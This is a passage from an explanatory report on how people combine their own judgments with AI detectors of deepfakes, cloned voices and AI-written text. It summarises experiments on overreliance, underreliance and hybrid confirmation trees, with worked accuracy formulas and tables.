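| Other students | 28.7 | 28.1 | 27.3 | 0.33 |

Students who saw ChatGPT's estimates moved more than halfway toward them, while those who saw other students' estimates moved only a third of the way, although the two sources were almost equally accurate. Both groups improved, and the ChatGPT group's final estimates were slightly better.

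On average, the final estimates were also slightly better than the advice alone, by 1.3 points when the advice came from ChatGPT and 0.8 when it came from other students. These differences are small and may be due to chance, so they are weak evidence of synergy. Compromise may also explain them. If a person wrote 60% of an article, a student who says 40% misses by 20 points and an adviser who says 90% misses by 30, but a compromise of 65% misses by only 5. The student doesn't need to know who is right, as long as the two tend to err in different directions. Since the same thing happened with advice from other students, it probably has little to do with AI. A detector that only labels a text "AI" or "human" gives people less room to compromise.

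Accuracy improved most when the advice was good and students gave it a lot of weight. Among students who gave it little weight, its quality made little difference, partly because advice that students ignore can't change their estimates. When the advice was poor, students were less likely to improve with ChatGPT's advice than with another student's, presumably because they moved their estimates further toward ChatGPT's.

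Students also did not always give the most weight to the most accurate source. In additional sessions in 2025, 133 new students gave an average weight of 0.55 to linguists' advice, 0.51 to ChatGPT's and 0.32 to earlier participants'. Yet the linguists' estimates missed by an average of 30.8 points, compared with 27.8 for ChatGPT's. The 11 linguists, unlike the students, received no reward for accuracy, so they may have made less effort. The students never saw how accurate each adviser was, so they had to rely on their beliefs about it.

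This experiment is only a rough guide to how people would use a dedicated detector. GPT-2's writing is far less convincing than that of current models, and GPT-4 was used as a general chatbot. GPT-4 was also asked how "real" each article was, which is not quite the question the students answered. A system given the students' question might have offered better advice.

### How common is synergy?

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments covered many tasks besides detection, including medical diagnosis and image classification. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

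To compare such different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), a medium to large improvement that counts as augmentation. They did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39), a small loss, so there was no synergy on average.

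The average conceals large differences, and much depended on which partner was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with a g of −0.54. Two tasks from one study illustrate this. Both used the same kind of participants, the same interface and an AI system that was 73% accurate:

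| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The review task is the closest to judging synthetic text, although people can write fake reviews too. People gained 14 points with the AI's help but would have gained 18 by accepting every verdict. In the bird task, an equally accurate AI helped people reach 90%.

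Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This seems plausible, but part of the pattern may be explained by how often people are right when they disagree with the AI. People who reject its advice fairly often lose little accuracy if they are usually right in those disagreements, but a lot if they are usually wrong.

The detection trials fit the pattern. The table shows how much of the accuracy gap between people and the detector closed when people saw the verdict. A figure above 100% would mean synergy, with people who saw the verdict outperforming the detector alone. For *PITCH*, the table uses the detector's accuracy on the trial's own responses.

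| Task | People alone | Detector alone | People with the verdict | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered videos (Groh and colleagues) | 66% | 80% | 73% | 50% |
| Cloned voices (Mittal and colleagues) | 72.6% | about 84.5% | 79.4% | 57% |
| Fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% | 78% |

Whether a person and a detector together can do better than either one alone depends on the kind of synthetic message. On ordinary AI text, the best commercial detectors make almost no errors and most readers are close to guessing, so a reader who overrules the detector will nearly always be wrong. The gap between detectors and listeners may be much smaller for voices from unfamiliar generators, as the weak results in Sharma and Wang's test suggest. If listeners and detectors also make different mistakes on these voices, a listener could catch some of the detector's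 errors.

Neither *PITCH* nor the Osaka experiment tested these situations. The method in *PITCH* depends on the caller's cooperation, so it can't be used on a recorded robocall or a voice in an online video. The Osaka students had no dedicated detector to consult, and Fu and Hanaki suggest that future experiments provide one and use text from newer models. The 2026 listening game used current voices and a dedicated detector, but players saw the detector's verdict only after giving their final answer, so the results can't show whether it would have helped them.

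## When do people follow a wrong verdict, and when do they reject a right one?

People often reject a correct verdict that someone is being deceptive, especially if they did not ask for the software's opinion. They follow more wrong verdicts when correcting the software takes extra work, and probably also when they chose to consult it. Much of the evidence comes from studies of lie detection, photographs and data checking, because few experiments on synthetic speech or text have examined why people accept or reject a detector's verdict.

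### Four possible outcomes

| | Person accepts the verdict | Person refuses the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Detector right | Correct answer | Underreliance |
| Detector wrong | Overreliance | Correct answer |

Following a detector more often reduces underreliance but increases overreliance, unless people can tell its good verdicts from its bad ones. Suppose a detector contradicts 100 of a person's first answers and is right in 70 of those cases:

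| How the person responds | Right verdicts refused | Wrong verdicts followed | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 40% of verdicts, chosen at random | 42 | 12 | 46 |
| Follows 80% of verdicts, chosen at random | 14 | 24 | 62 |
| Follows every verdict | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Follows 80% of right verdicts and 40% of wrong ones | 14 | 12 | 74 |

Following the detector at random in 80% of cases instead of 40% helps only because this detector is usually right. If it were right in 30 of the 100 cases, the same change would lower the number of correct answers from 54 to 38. Only the person in the last row does better than someone who always copies the detector, because that person can tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this ability "appropriate reliance". The listeners in the *PITCH* trial showed a little of it, since they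 switched to right verdicts more often than to wrong ones.

Attempts to change how much people rely on AI often make them follow fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones, or the reverse. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from images with AI advice. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but people generally became no better at relying on the AI appropriately. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), by contrast, AI-written explanations led people to accept more answers and catch fewer errors.

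Someone who agrees with a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake alone, so they may not have relied on it. To measure reliance, researchers need to record a first answer before they show the verdict, or compare people who see verdicts with people who don't.

Even switching to a wrong verdict can be sensible. If a detector is right in 70 of 100 disagreements and people can't tell its wrong verdicts from its right ones, they do best by accepting all 100, although 30 of them will count as overreliance. For this reason, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends also tracking whether people check the AI's answers and how confident they are. People who never check may be relying on the AI too much even if its answers happen to be right.

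### Paying for a detector that didn't help

The clearest sign of too much trust in a text detector comes from an experiment with 158 students at two Japanese universities. In *Paying AI to Detect AI*, Fu and Hanaki (2025) asked the students to read 22 short news articles and estimate what percentage of each one AI had written. The students read each article for up to 30 seconds and gave a first estimate, then had up to two minutes to reread it and revise their answer, either alone or with help they had paid for.

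About half of the students could get help by chatting with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to act as a detector. The others could chat with another student. Some students judged articles containing text from GPT-2, and others judged articles containing text from the much newer GPT-4o.

Before each half of the experiment, students bid between 0 and 500 yen for help. For comparison, they earned about 2,850 yen on average for the whole session. In every round, the computer drew a random price, and students who had bid enough generally got help at that price. Under such rules, people do best by bidding what they think the help is worth.

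| Help on offer | AI text from | Average bid, first half | Average bid, second half | Accuracy, first estimate | Accuracy, final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | GPT-2 | 202 yen | 213 yen | 72.5% | 76.3% |
| Another student | GPT-2 | 87 yen | 76 yen | 72.1% | 75.9% |
| Detector | GPT-4o | 207 yen | 244 yen | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| Another student | GPT-4o | 110 yen | 92 yen | 68.8% | 70.0% |

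Accuracy here is 100% minus the average difference, in percentage points, between students' answers and the correct ones, so a student who always answered 50% would have scored 72.5%. The figures cover all rounds, including those without help.

Students bid about twice as much for the detector as for another student's help, but the detector did not improve their estimates any more than that help did. On articles with GPT-4o text, both groups would have done better by answering 50% every time. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge each article 25 times on its own. It was more accurate than the students' first estimates on GPT-2 articles but less accurate on GPT-4o articles, where the students overestimated how well it would do.

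Fu and Hanaki also calculate that buying help left students worse off. Rounds with the detector were worth 278 to 310 yen less than rounds without it, compared with a loss of 156 to 225 yen for help from another student. These losses are probably too high, because the calculation charges students their full bid, and the price they faced would have been about half that on average. The comparison between groups was much the same when the researchers used this lower price.

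The evidence that demand rose after feedback is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Halfway through, students saw how accurate they had been with and without help. Those who could buy the detector were then more likely to raise their bids than those who could buy another student's help. But the distribution of bids did not change significantly in any group, and students became less likely to say AI was better than people at the task.

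Bidding high for the chatbot is also different from following a wrong verdict. Some students may have bid more for it because it answered immediately, or because they expected another student to be as unsure as they were. The experiment is good evidence that people expect too much from a general chatbot used as a detector, but weaker evidence about how they would treat a dedicated detector's mistakes.

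### When the verdict accuses someone

In two experiments on lie detection, people trusted the software too little. Detecting lies differs from detecting synthetic messages, but in both tasks the software flags messages as suspect, and people judge those messages poorly on their own.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, analyzed answers from 373 people who each read ten accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident. Half the accounts contained lies. An invented AI model rated each account from −50 (confident it was a lie) to +50 (confident it was true), and participants then gave their own rating on the same scale. Some were told the model was 54% accurate and others 89%, and its verdicts were right about that often.

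Participants' ratings differed most from the model's when it classified an account as a lie. On average, they rated those accounts 19 points closer to "true" than the model did, but rated the accounts it classified as true only 5 points closer to "lie". Their ratings stayed closer to those of the more accurate model. They also departed further from the model's verdicts when it was more confident, which surprised the researchers.

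The rating scale may explain part of the effect of confidence. The participants' slider started at zero, and some people may avoid extreme ratings. Someone who rates an account −20 agrees with the model that it is a lie, but their rating is 5 points from a model rating of −25 and 25 points from one of −45. This person would seem to reject the more confident verdict more strongly, even though they agree with both.

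However, cautious ratings can't explain the whole result. With the 89% accurate model, participants had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the model alone. AUC is the chance that a random true account is rated more truthful than a random lie, although the paper's discussion calls these figures accuracy. The model put both accounts on the correct side of zero in about 79% of such pairs (0.89 × 0.89), so if participants had only softened its ratings, they would have scored at least about 0.79. They must therefore have reversed some of its verdicts, and on balance this made their judgments worse.

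Participants who saw verdicts from the 54% accurate model scored 57%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. The experiment had no group without a model, so it doesn't show whether seeing the verdicts helped.

### People who ask for a verdict

Whether people follow a verdict seems to depend heavily on whether they asked for it. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*. They trained a real algorithm that was right 67% of the time, then asked 2,040 people to judge one statement each about someone's weekend plans. The judges earned £0.50 for a correct answer. They knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the statement's writer a bonus.

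The researchers randomly divided the judges into four groups. One group had no algorithm, and another saw the algorithm's verdict automatically. A third could buy the verdict for £0.05, and 31% did so. The fourth group had the same offer, but the researchers withheld the verdict and refunded the money.

| Judges | Accepted "true" verdicts | Accepted "lie" verdicts | Accused the author | Accuracy |
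|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | – | 19% | 46% |
| Saw the verdict automatically | 87% | 40% | 30% | 56% |
| Bought the verdict | 94% | 85% | 58% | 58% |

Judges who were shown the verdict without having to buy it accepted most "true" verdicts but rejected most "lie" verdicts. If they had always followed the algorithm, they would have been correct about 67% of the time. Judges who bought the verdict accepted nearly all verdicts of both kinds, so they risked following wrong ones, since about 37% of the algorithm's "lie" verdicts were wrong.

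The 40% figure may be an average of two very different groups. If 31% of the judges who saw the verdict automatically behaved like the buyers, and the rest ignored it and accused about 20% of authors, the accusation rate would be 40% after a "lie" verdict and 15% after a "true" one, close to the actual 40% and 13%. Von Schenk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the overall accusation rates. If they are right, improving a warning might achieve little because most people ignore it, while those who consult a detector may need more protection from its mistakes.

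Why buyers were so willing to follow the algorithm is less clear. They do not seem to have been much more suspicious from the start. Of the judges who asked for a verdict but did not receive one, 28% accused the author, compared with 21% of those in the same group who had not asked, and this difference was not statistically significant. Paying for the verdict may have made people feel committed to it, or the people who trusted the algorithm most may have been the ones who paid. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

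A bank employee who runs a suspicious call through a detector chooses to consult it, as the buyers did. Someone who sees an automatic "AI-generated" label under a post is more like the judges who had no choice. People could therefore rely too much on a detector at the bank and too little on the same detector on social media.

### What people do with a stated error rate

People may also respond unexpectedly to a detector's published error rate. In *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) recruited 400 people to judge photographs of faces, and 390 gave usable answers. Each participant used two invented detectors, one with a stated false alarm rate of 3% and the other 30%. Half the participants first read about a fake kidnapping and a case of cyberbullying, which the researchers hoped would make deepfakes seem riskier.

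Both detectors were actually right exactly half the time, so their verdicts contained no information, which makes their influence easy to measure. The last column below, calculated from the published averages, shows how much more often participants answered "synthetic" when the detector's verdict was "synthetic" than when it was "real".

| Participants | Stated false alarm rate | Accepted "synthetic" verdicts | Accepted "real" verdicts | Influence of the verdict |
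|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stories | 3% | 59% | 67% | 26 points |
| No stories | 30% | 53% | 74% | 27 points |
| Read the stories | 3% | 57% | 70% | 27 points |
| Read the stories | 30% | 63% | 72% | 35 points |

A higher false alarm rate made participants who had not read the stories accept fewer "synthetic" verdicts and more "real" ones. They may have reasoned that a detector that flags too many real photos will rarely miss a fake. But the total influence of the verdicts barely changed.

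People who had read the stories were influenced more by the detector with the *higher* false alarm rate. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people who see more danger prefer a cautious detector. That is plausible, but the stories did not produce a significant difference in perceived risk between the two groups when the researchers measured it at the end.

The instructions may also have confused people. They illustrated the 30% false alarm rate by saying that 30 of every 100 photos identified as fake were actually real. That is the share of flags that are wrong, whereas the false alarm rate is the share of real photos that get flagged. The instructions also said that the detector with the 30% rate "rarely" mistook real images for fakes. So the experiment is better evidence that people accept useless verdicts than that perceived risk changes their behavior. A company that publishes its detector's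 error rate should explain the rate with an example of the flags a user is likely to see.

### Automation bias and the effort of checking

A common explanation for overreliance is automation bias, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define in *International AI Safety Report 2026* as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. They cite evidence from aviation, medical diagnosis and writing with a chatbot. People sometimes act on a system's wrong advice, and sometimes overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. With a voice detector, the second error would mean accepting a cloned voice because no warning appeared.

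The size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect with an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of company emissions. The task has little to do with synthetic media, but the experiment directly tests whether people accept wrong suggestions to avoid work.

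In the experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), some participants only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while others also had to enter the correct figure. Those with the extra work corrected fewer suggestions and missed more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). Overreliance rose and underreliance fell, much as in the invented example of a person who follows more verdicts at random. Someone who measured only the missed errors would have concluded that the extra work made people worse at the task.

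Participants caught 82% of the errors they could see by comparing the suggestion with the table, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. Checking a detector's verdict on a voice is probably more like catching the second kind of error, because a listener usually has nothing reliable to compare the voice with.

### Which explanations have researchers tested?

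Overconfidence is a plausible reason for rejecting right verdicts, and three experiments support it. In Loconte and colleagues' study, people who thought they were better than the model departed further from its ratings (r = 0.34). In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, judges were less likely to buy a verdict if they thought they could beat the algorithm. Students in Fu and Hanaki's experiment who overestimated their own accuracy bid less for help. In Erscoi and Kinnunen's speech study, listeners were confident in their judgments although they could barely detect synthetic segments. They had no detector, so the study doesn't show whether overconfidence leads listeners to reject right verdicts.

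These results are all correlations, and none of the researchers changed people's confidence to see whether their reliance changed too. In both lie-detection experiments, participants rated themselves only after the task, so some may have been justifying what they had already done. Not everyone is overconfident, either, as the Japanese students tended to underestimate the accuracy of their first estimates.

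The social consequences of accusing someone could explain why people resist "lie" verdicts in particular. Yet how guilty judges expected to feel about a false accusation did not predict whether they bought the algorithm's verdict, and participants in Loconte and colleagues' study resisted accusations even though they knew of no consequences for the writers. Both research teams also mention truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. That assumption would produce the same resistance without any concern for the accused. Neither experiment varied the consequences of an accusation, so their role remains conjecture. If they do matter, they should matter more with a live caller who may take offense than with an anonymous article.

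There is stronger evidence that people's beliefs about the AI matter. Loconte and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two models, so participants probably stayed closer to the better one because they knew about the difference in accuracy. General attitudes toward AI also seem to matter. In the emissions experiment, 1,230 participants had answered questions about AI at least a week earlier. The more skeptical participants caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its correct suggestions. They were more accurate overall, perhaps partly because four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong. Skepticism would be less useful with a detector that is right 95% of the time.

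People's stated trust in a detector may not predict whether they follow it. The participants who judged faces reported slightly more trust in the detector with the lower false alarm rate (3.75 versus 3.62 on a seven-point scale), but their trust did not predict whether they followed either detector.

Time pressure may affect how people respond to a detector's verdict during a phone scam, but none of these experiments compared people who had more time with people who had less. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people followed an AI's suggestion more closely when time was short. In their own experiment, people who spent longer missed fewer errors but rejected more correct suggestions, though this is only a correlation. More time might make people more willing to disagree with a detector without making them much better at choosing when to do so.

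Lack of feedback could matter because people need to see a detector's mistakes to learn when to doubt it. Bengio and colleagues report that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later. Yet in the emissions experiment, it made no meaningful difference whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. Participants were never told which suggestions were wrong, so many may not have noticed. Fu and Hanaki gave all their students feedback, so they had no comparison group without it. These experiments therefore leave the effect of feedback on reliance largely untested. In everyday life, someone who ignores a correct warning about a cloned voice may discover the mistake only after sending money, and someone who hangs up on a genuine caller may never find out.

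## Which ways of combining people and detectors work best?

When a person must make the final decision, having the person and the detector judge separately and a second person settle disagreements usually works better than showing the person the detector's verdict. A good detector alone is often more accurate than either arrangement. People add the most when they are about as accurate as the detector or better, as they are with some kinds of video and may be with voices from unfamiliar generators.

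### Keeping the judgments separate

In the experiments described so far, people gave their final answer after seeing the detector's verdict. In a hybrid confirmation tree, one person and the detector instead judge each item independently. If they agree, that answer is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the item without help, and that person's answer is final.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. The tasks ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to predicting whether offenders would be rearrested, and one dataset came from Groh and colleagues' experiment with deepfake videos. None of the datasets involved synthetic speech or AI-written text. The researchers simulated the confirmation tree by taking answers that people had given without AI help, pairing them in every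 possible way and working out what the tree would have decided. In real use, the second person might know that every item they see is disputed, which could change how they answer.

The tree was more accurate than the advisor arrangement in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). The gain ranged from 0.2 points for beer reviews to 6.6 for fake hotel reviews, and was 4.6 for the deepfake videos. In four datasets it was too uncertain to rule out zero gain. But the tree takes more work, because 20% to 49% of cases needed a second person (42% for the deepfakes).

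The tree did better mainly because people who saw the AI's advice rarely changed their minds. When the AI contradicted them, they adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The second person in the tree, who had not seen the advice, agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong.

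Out of 100 typical cases, people and the AI disagreed on about 34, and the AI was right in about 21 of those. At these rates, people who saw the AI's advice would get about 18 of the 34 right, and the tree would get about 21, the same as copying the AI every time.

Berger and colleagues also measure sensitivity (d') and bias (c) in how people respond to advice, counting an accepted right answer as a hit and an accepted wrong answer as a false alarm. People accepted 34% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, which gives a d' of 0.43 and a c of +0.63, so they could barely tell good advice from bad and leaned strongly toward refusing advice. The acceptance rates from the *PITCH* trial give almost the same d' (0.41), but people there leaned less toward refusing (a c of +0.32).

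### How the two arrangements compare on paper

Let H be the accuracy of a person working alone and A the accuracy of the detector. If everyone's errors are unrelated and both people are equally accurate, the tree's accuracy is

HA + H(1 − A)H + (1 − H)AH

The first term covers items that the first person and the detector both get right. The second covers items that both people get right but the detector gets wrong. The third covers items that the detector and the second person get right but the first person gets wrong.

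For the advisor arrangement, let u be the share of right verdicts that people adopt when the detector contradicts them, and w the share of wrong ones. The accuracy is then

HA + H(1 − A)(1 − w) + (1 − H)Au

Suppose a person is right 65% of the time, a detector is right 80% of the time, and people respond to advice as they did on average in the ten datasets (u = 0.34 and w = 0.20). The tree's accuracy is then 0.520 + 0.085 + 0.182, or 78.7%, and the advisor arrangement's is 0.520 + 0.104 + 0.095, or 71.9%.

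| Arrangement | Accuracy | People needed per item, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 65.0% | 1 |
| Vote of up to three people | 71.8% | 2.46 |
| Person who sees the verdict | 71.9% | 1 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 78.7% | 1.41 |
| Detector alone | 80.0% | 0 |

In the vote, a third person takes part only if the first two disagree. The tree is more accurate than this vote whenever the detector is more accurate than a single person.

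The advisor arrangement could still be the most accurate if people were better at judging advice. Someone who accepted 80% of right verdicts and 40% of wrong ones would reach 82.2% accuracy in this example, more than either the tree or the detector alone. But that would require a d' of about 1.1 for telling right verdicts from wrong ones, well over twice what people achieved in these datasets.

### When two people can improve on a detector

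The tree's answer differs from the detector's only when both people disagree with the detector. This helps if both people are right, which has a probability of H²(1 − A), and hurts if both are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − H)²A. The tree is therefore more accurate than the detector alone only if

(H / (1 − H))² > A / (1 − A)

This condition follows from Berger and colleagues' formula, though they do not state it, and like the formula it assumes unrelated errors. A person who is right 65% of the time has odds of 0.65 to 0.35, or 1.86, of being right. Squaring that gives 3.45, which are the odds for a detector with 77.5% accuracy. Adding two such people would improve a detector that is less than 77.5% accurate and worsen one that is more accurate.

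| Accuracy of each person | The tree helps only if the detector is below |
|---|---|
| 55% | 59.9% |
| 60% | 69.2% |
| 65% | 77.5% |
| 70% | 84.5% |
| 80% | 94.1% |
| 90% | 98.8% |

For ordinary AI-written text, this is a strong argument against the tree. The tree would improve on a detector that is right 98% of the time only if each reader were right more than 87.5% of the time. With readers at the 52% average that Diel and colleagues calculated, the tree would be right only about 76% of the time. The five unusually accurate readers in Russell and colleagues' study averaged about 91%, so two of them could in principle improve on a detector that is right up to about 99% of the time, but few organizations could find such readers.

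Recordings from familiar voice generators give a similar result. Players in Müller and Choong's 2026 game were right about 68% of the time if real and synthetic clips count equally, while the detector was right 94.5% of the time. A tree combining these players with this detector would be right about 87% of the time, and listeners would have to be right about 81% of the time to help.

The two people don't have to be equally skilled. If their accuracy differs, the product of their odds replaces the square. A 65% accurate person backed by a 90% accurate one could improve a detector that is up to 94% accurate, so it makes sense for an organization to save its best judges for disputed items.

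Berger and colleagues recommend this too. In their data, when the second person in the tree came from the most accurate third, the least accurate third did 17 points better than with AI advice. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers ranked people by the same unaided answers they then used in the tree. Some of the people ranked as most accurate may just have been lucky, especially in the deepfake data, where each person had judged only about ten videos.

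### When people and detectors make the same mistakes

Errors are rarely unrelated. If two people tend to misjudge the same items, they will more often be wrong together and overrule a detector that was right. Suppose two people are each 65% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, while the detector's errors are unrelated to theirs. The tree would then help only if the detector's accuracy were below about 72%, instead of 77.5%. The second person is also less useful if people tend to misjudge the same items as the detector, because they will often confirm its mistakes. The 47% rejection rate for wrong AI answers suggests that this happened in the ten datasets.

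*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by much of the same team, confirms that the condition is optimistic. The researchers tested the tree on six datasets, including unaided judgments from the deepfake experiment. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a vote of up to three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six datasets, even at predicting rearrests, where the AI was only slightly more accurate than a single person and the condition implied that the tree would beat the AI.

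The counts from *PITCH* allow a rough estimate of how much a second listener would help with cloned voices. The first listener and the software disagreed in 29% of responses and were both wrong in 6.8%, compared with the 4.2% expected if their errors were unrelated. If a second listener had settled the disagreements with the usual accuracy of 72.6%, the final answers would have been right about 85% of the time. Using the 71% and 47% rates from the ten datasets instead gives about 83%. Both results are better than the 79.4% that listeners achieved after seeing the software's verdict, but about the same as using the software alone or letting it decide when it was more confident than the listener. A bank would also need a second employee available while the caller waited.

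Shared errors may be a particular problem with speech. Sun and colleagues report that people and detectors tended to fail on similar types of fakes in the 2021 listening game. In the 2026 results, systems that build speech piece by piece were the hardest family for the detector and also hard for players, which fits this pattern. Even if the errors within that family were unrelated, the tree would catch about 81% of the fakes, slightly fewer than the detector's 83.7%.

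### When fakes are rare

The formulas use a single accuracy figure, but people and detectors may recognize one kind of item better than the other, in which case the proportion of synthetic items affects the result. Applying the tree's formula separately to synthetic and genuine items solves this problem. The first calculation uses the hit rates, and the second uses the shares of genuine items judged correctly.

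Suppose the inbox example involved 1,000 voice clips, 20 of them fake, and the same detector, which catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips. Suppose also that people do as well as the players in the 2026 game, who caught 71.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 35.9% of the genuine clips. In the simpler arrangement in the last row, one person rechecks only the clips that the detector flags, and a clip counts as synthetic only if that person also judges it synthetic.

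| Arrangement | Fakes caught (of 20) | Genuine clips flagged (of 980) | Flags that are right | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 18 | 49 | 27% | 0 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 18 | 149 | 11% | 1,372 |
| Person rechecks flagged clips | 13 | 18 | 42% | 67 |

The tree wrongly flags three times as many genuine clips as the detector alone, because two suspicious listeners often overrule the detector when it is right. It also requires someone to listen to every clip. Rechecking takes far less work and avoids most false alarms, but it misses seven fakes, compared with two for the tree.

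An organization can adjust the tree by changing the detector's threshold. *The hybrid confirmation tree* explains that if the detector flags everything, one person's "fake" verdict is enough to make the final verdict "fake," and if it flags nothing, both people have to say "fake." Even when both have to say "fake," the listeners in this example would wrongly flag 12.9% of genuine clips (35.9% × 35.9%), so no threshold could bring the tree's false alarm rate down to the detector's 5%.

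These figures assume that people and detectors make unrelated errors and that listeners judge the same way when fakes are rare. People may say "fake" less often then, as Josephs and colleagues' video experiment suggests. That would mean fewer false alarms but also fewer fakes caught. A person who rechecks clips also knows that the detector flagged them, so the same problems could arise as when the detector serves as an advisor.

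### When people are better than the detectors

So far, detectors have usually outperformed the people they were paired with. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) describes an exception. The researchers asked volunteers to film themselves at home doing everyday things, such as drinking coffee or opening a closet, then made 500 face-swapped fakes with publicly available software. One hundred people judged a sample of these and 500 authentic home videos, and another hundred judged videos from DF40, a standard test collection of mostly well-framed faces. The researchers also tested 95 versions of existing detectors on both sets of videos.

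On the home videos, the average person was right 78.4% of the time and the average detector 53.7%, little better than guessing. On DF40, the averages were 74.3% for people and 61.0% for detectors. In another study, people also did better than programs on videos. They were right about two-thirds of the time, while the programs were at chance (University of Florida, 2026). On pictures of faces, the programs recognized fakes with up to 97% accuracy, and people did no better than chance.

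Postiglione and colleagues trained 32 detector designs on each of three research collections (leaving out one combination that didn't work) and averaged the results, so the home-video result doesn't show that people beat the best available detector. A company would choose its best detector or train one on home videos. The result does show how badly detectors can do on unfamiliar data that people find no harder than usual.

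The confirmation tree would be a poor choice when people are this much more accurate than the detector. If errors were unrelated, a tree combining people at 78.4% accuracy with a detector at 53.7% would reach about 80%, while a vote of up to three people would reach 88%.

Postiglione and colleagues tested another way of combining judgments, which was to average them. Each person or detector gave every video a score from 0 (certainly real) to 1 (certainly fake). The researchers averaged the scores within each group, giving more weight to judges who had been accurate on other videos, and then averaged the two group scores:

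combined score = (people's score + detectors' score) / 2

| Judge | DF40 | Home videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| One detector, on average | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People's average score | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Detectors' average score | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| Combined score | 94.1% | 92.4% |

About six people judged each video, and averaging their scores greatly improved accuracy. On DF40, where the people and the detectors were almost equally accurate, adding the detectors raised accuracy by another 5 points. This synergy fits the pattern in Groh and colleagues' video experiment, where a crowd and a model were also close in accuracy. On the home videos, adding the detectors did not improve on the people's accuracy.

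The combined score was never off by more than 0.7 on either collection. The researchers attribute this to people and detectors making different mistakes, since no video produced such a large error in both groups. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because large errors were so rare that an overlap would have been unlikely even by chance. Among the 1,000 DF40 videos, the people's average score had 19 large errors and the detectors' had one. On the home videos, the numbers were eight and seven. Averaging also makes extreme scores less common, because the combined score can be off by more than 0.7 only if both groups are off by more than 0.4.

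The 5-point gain on DF40 is better evidence that people and detectors make different mistakes, as are the differences in what affected their accuracy. Noise and color balance affected the detectors more consistently than they affected people. People were also clearly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while the detectors' confidence differed little. It is therefore reasonable to give more weight to confident people when judging videos, though the listeners in Gohsen and colleagues' speech experiment had almost no sense of when they were right.

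No comparable study has tested a combination of listeners and detectors on voices from unfamiliar generators, where the case for combining them looks strongest. If the players in the 2026 game and the best public detector in Sharma and Wang's test made unrelated errors, a decision tree combining their judgments would reach about 77%, compared with about 71% for the detector alone. But the players and the detector judged different clips, and shared errors would reduce the gain.

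### Do explanations help people judge a verdict?

*Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026) tested whether people rely on a detector more appropriately when it explains its verdicts visually. The 381 participants, all UK residents, judged pictures of faces. The explanations increased their accuracy and trust, but did not make their reliance more appropriate. Accuracy may have risen simply because participants followed a mostly correct detector more often. When explanations contained more information, participants often followed wrong advice and rejected right advice.

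Berger and colleagues also compared the confirmation tree with explained advice. The tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in two and worse in three. Three of the 11 mean little, because people in those groups saw highlighted words or example reviews but not the AI's verdict. The tree did worse only in the hotel-review task, where people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. People who saw the verdict and a statement of the AI's accuracy did 6 points better than the tree. When people do little better than guessing, persuading them to follow a good detector helps more than asking a second person.

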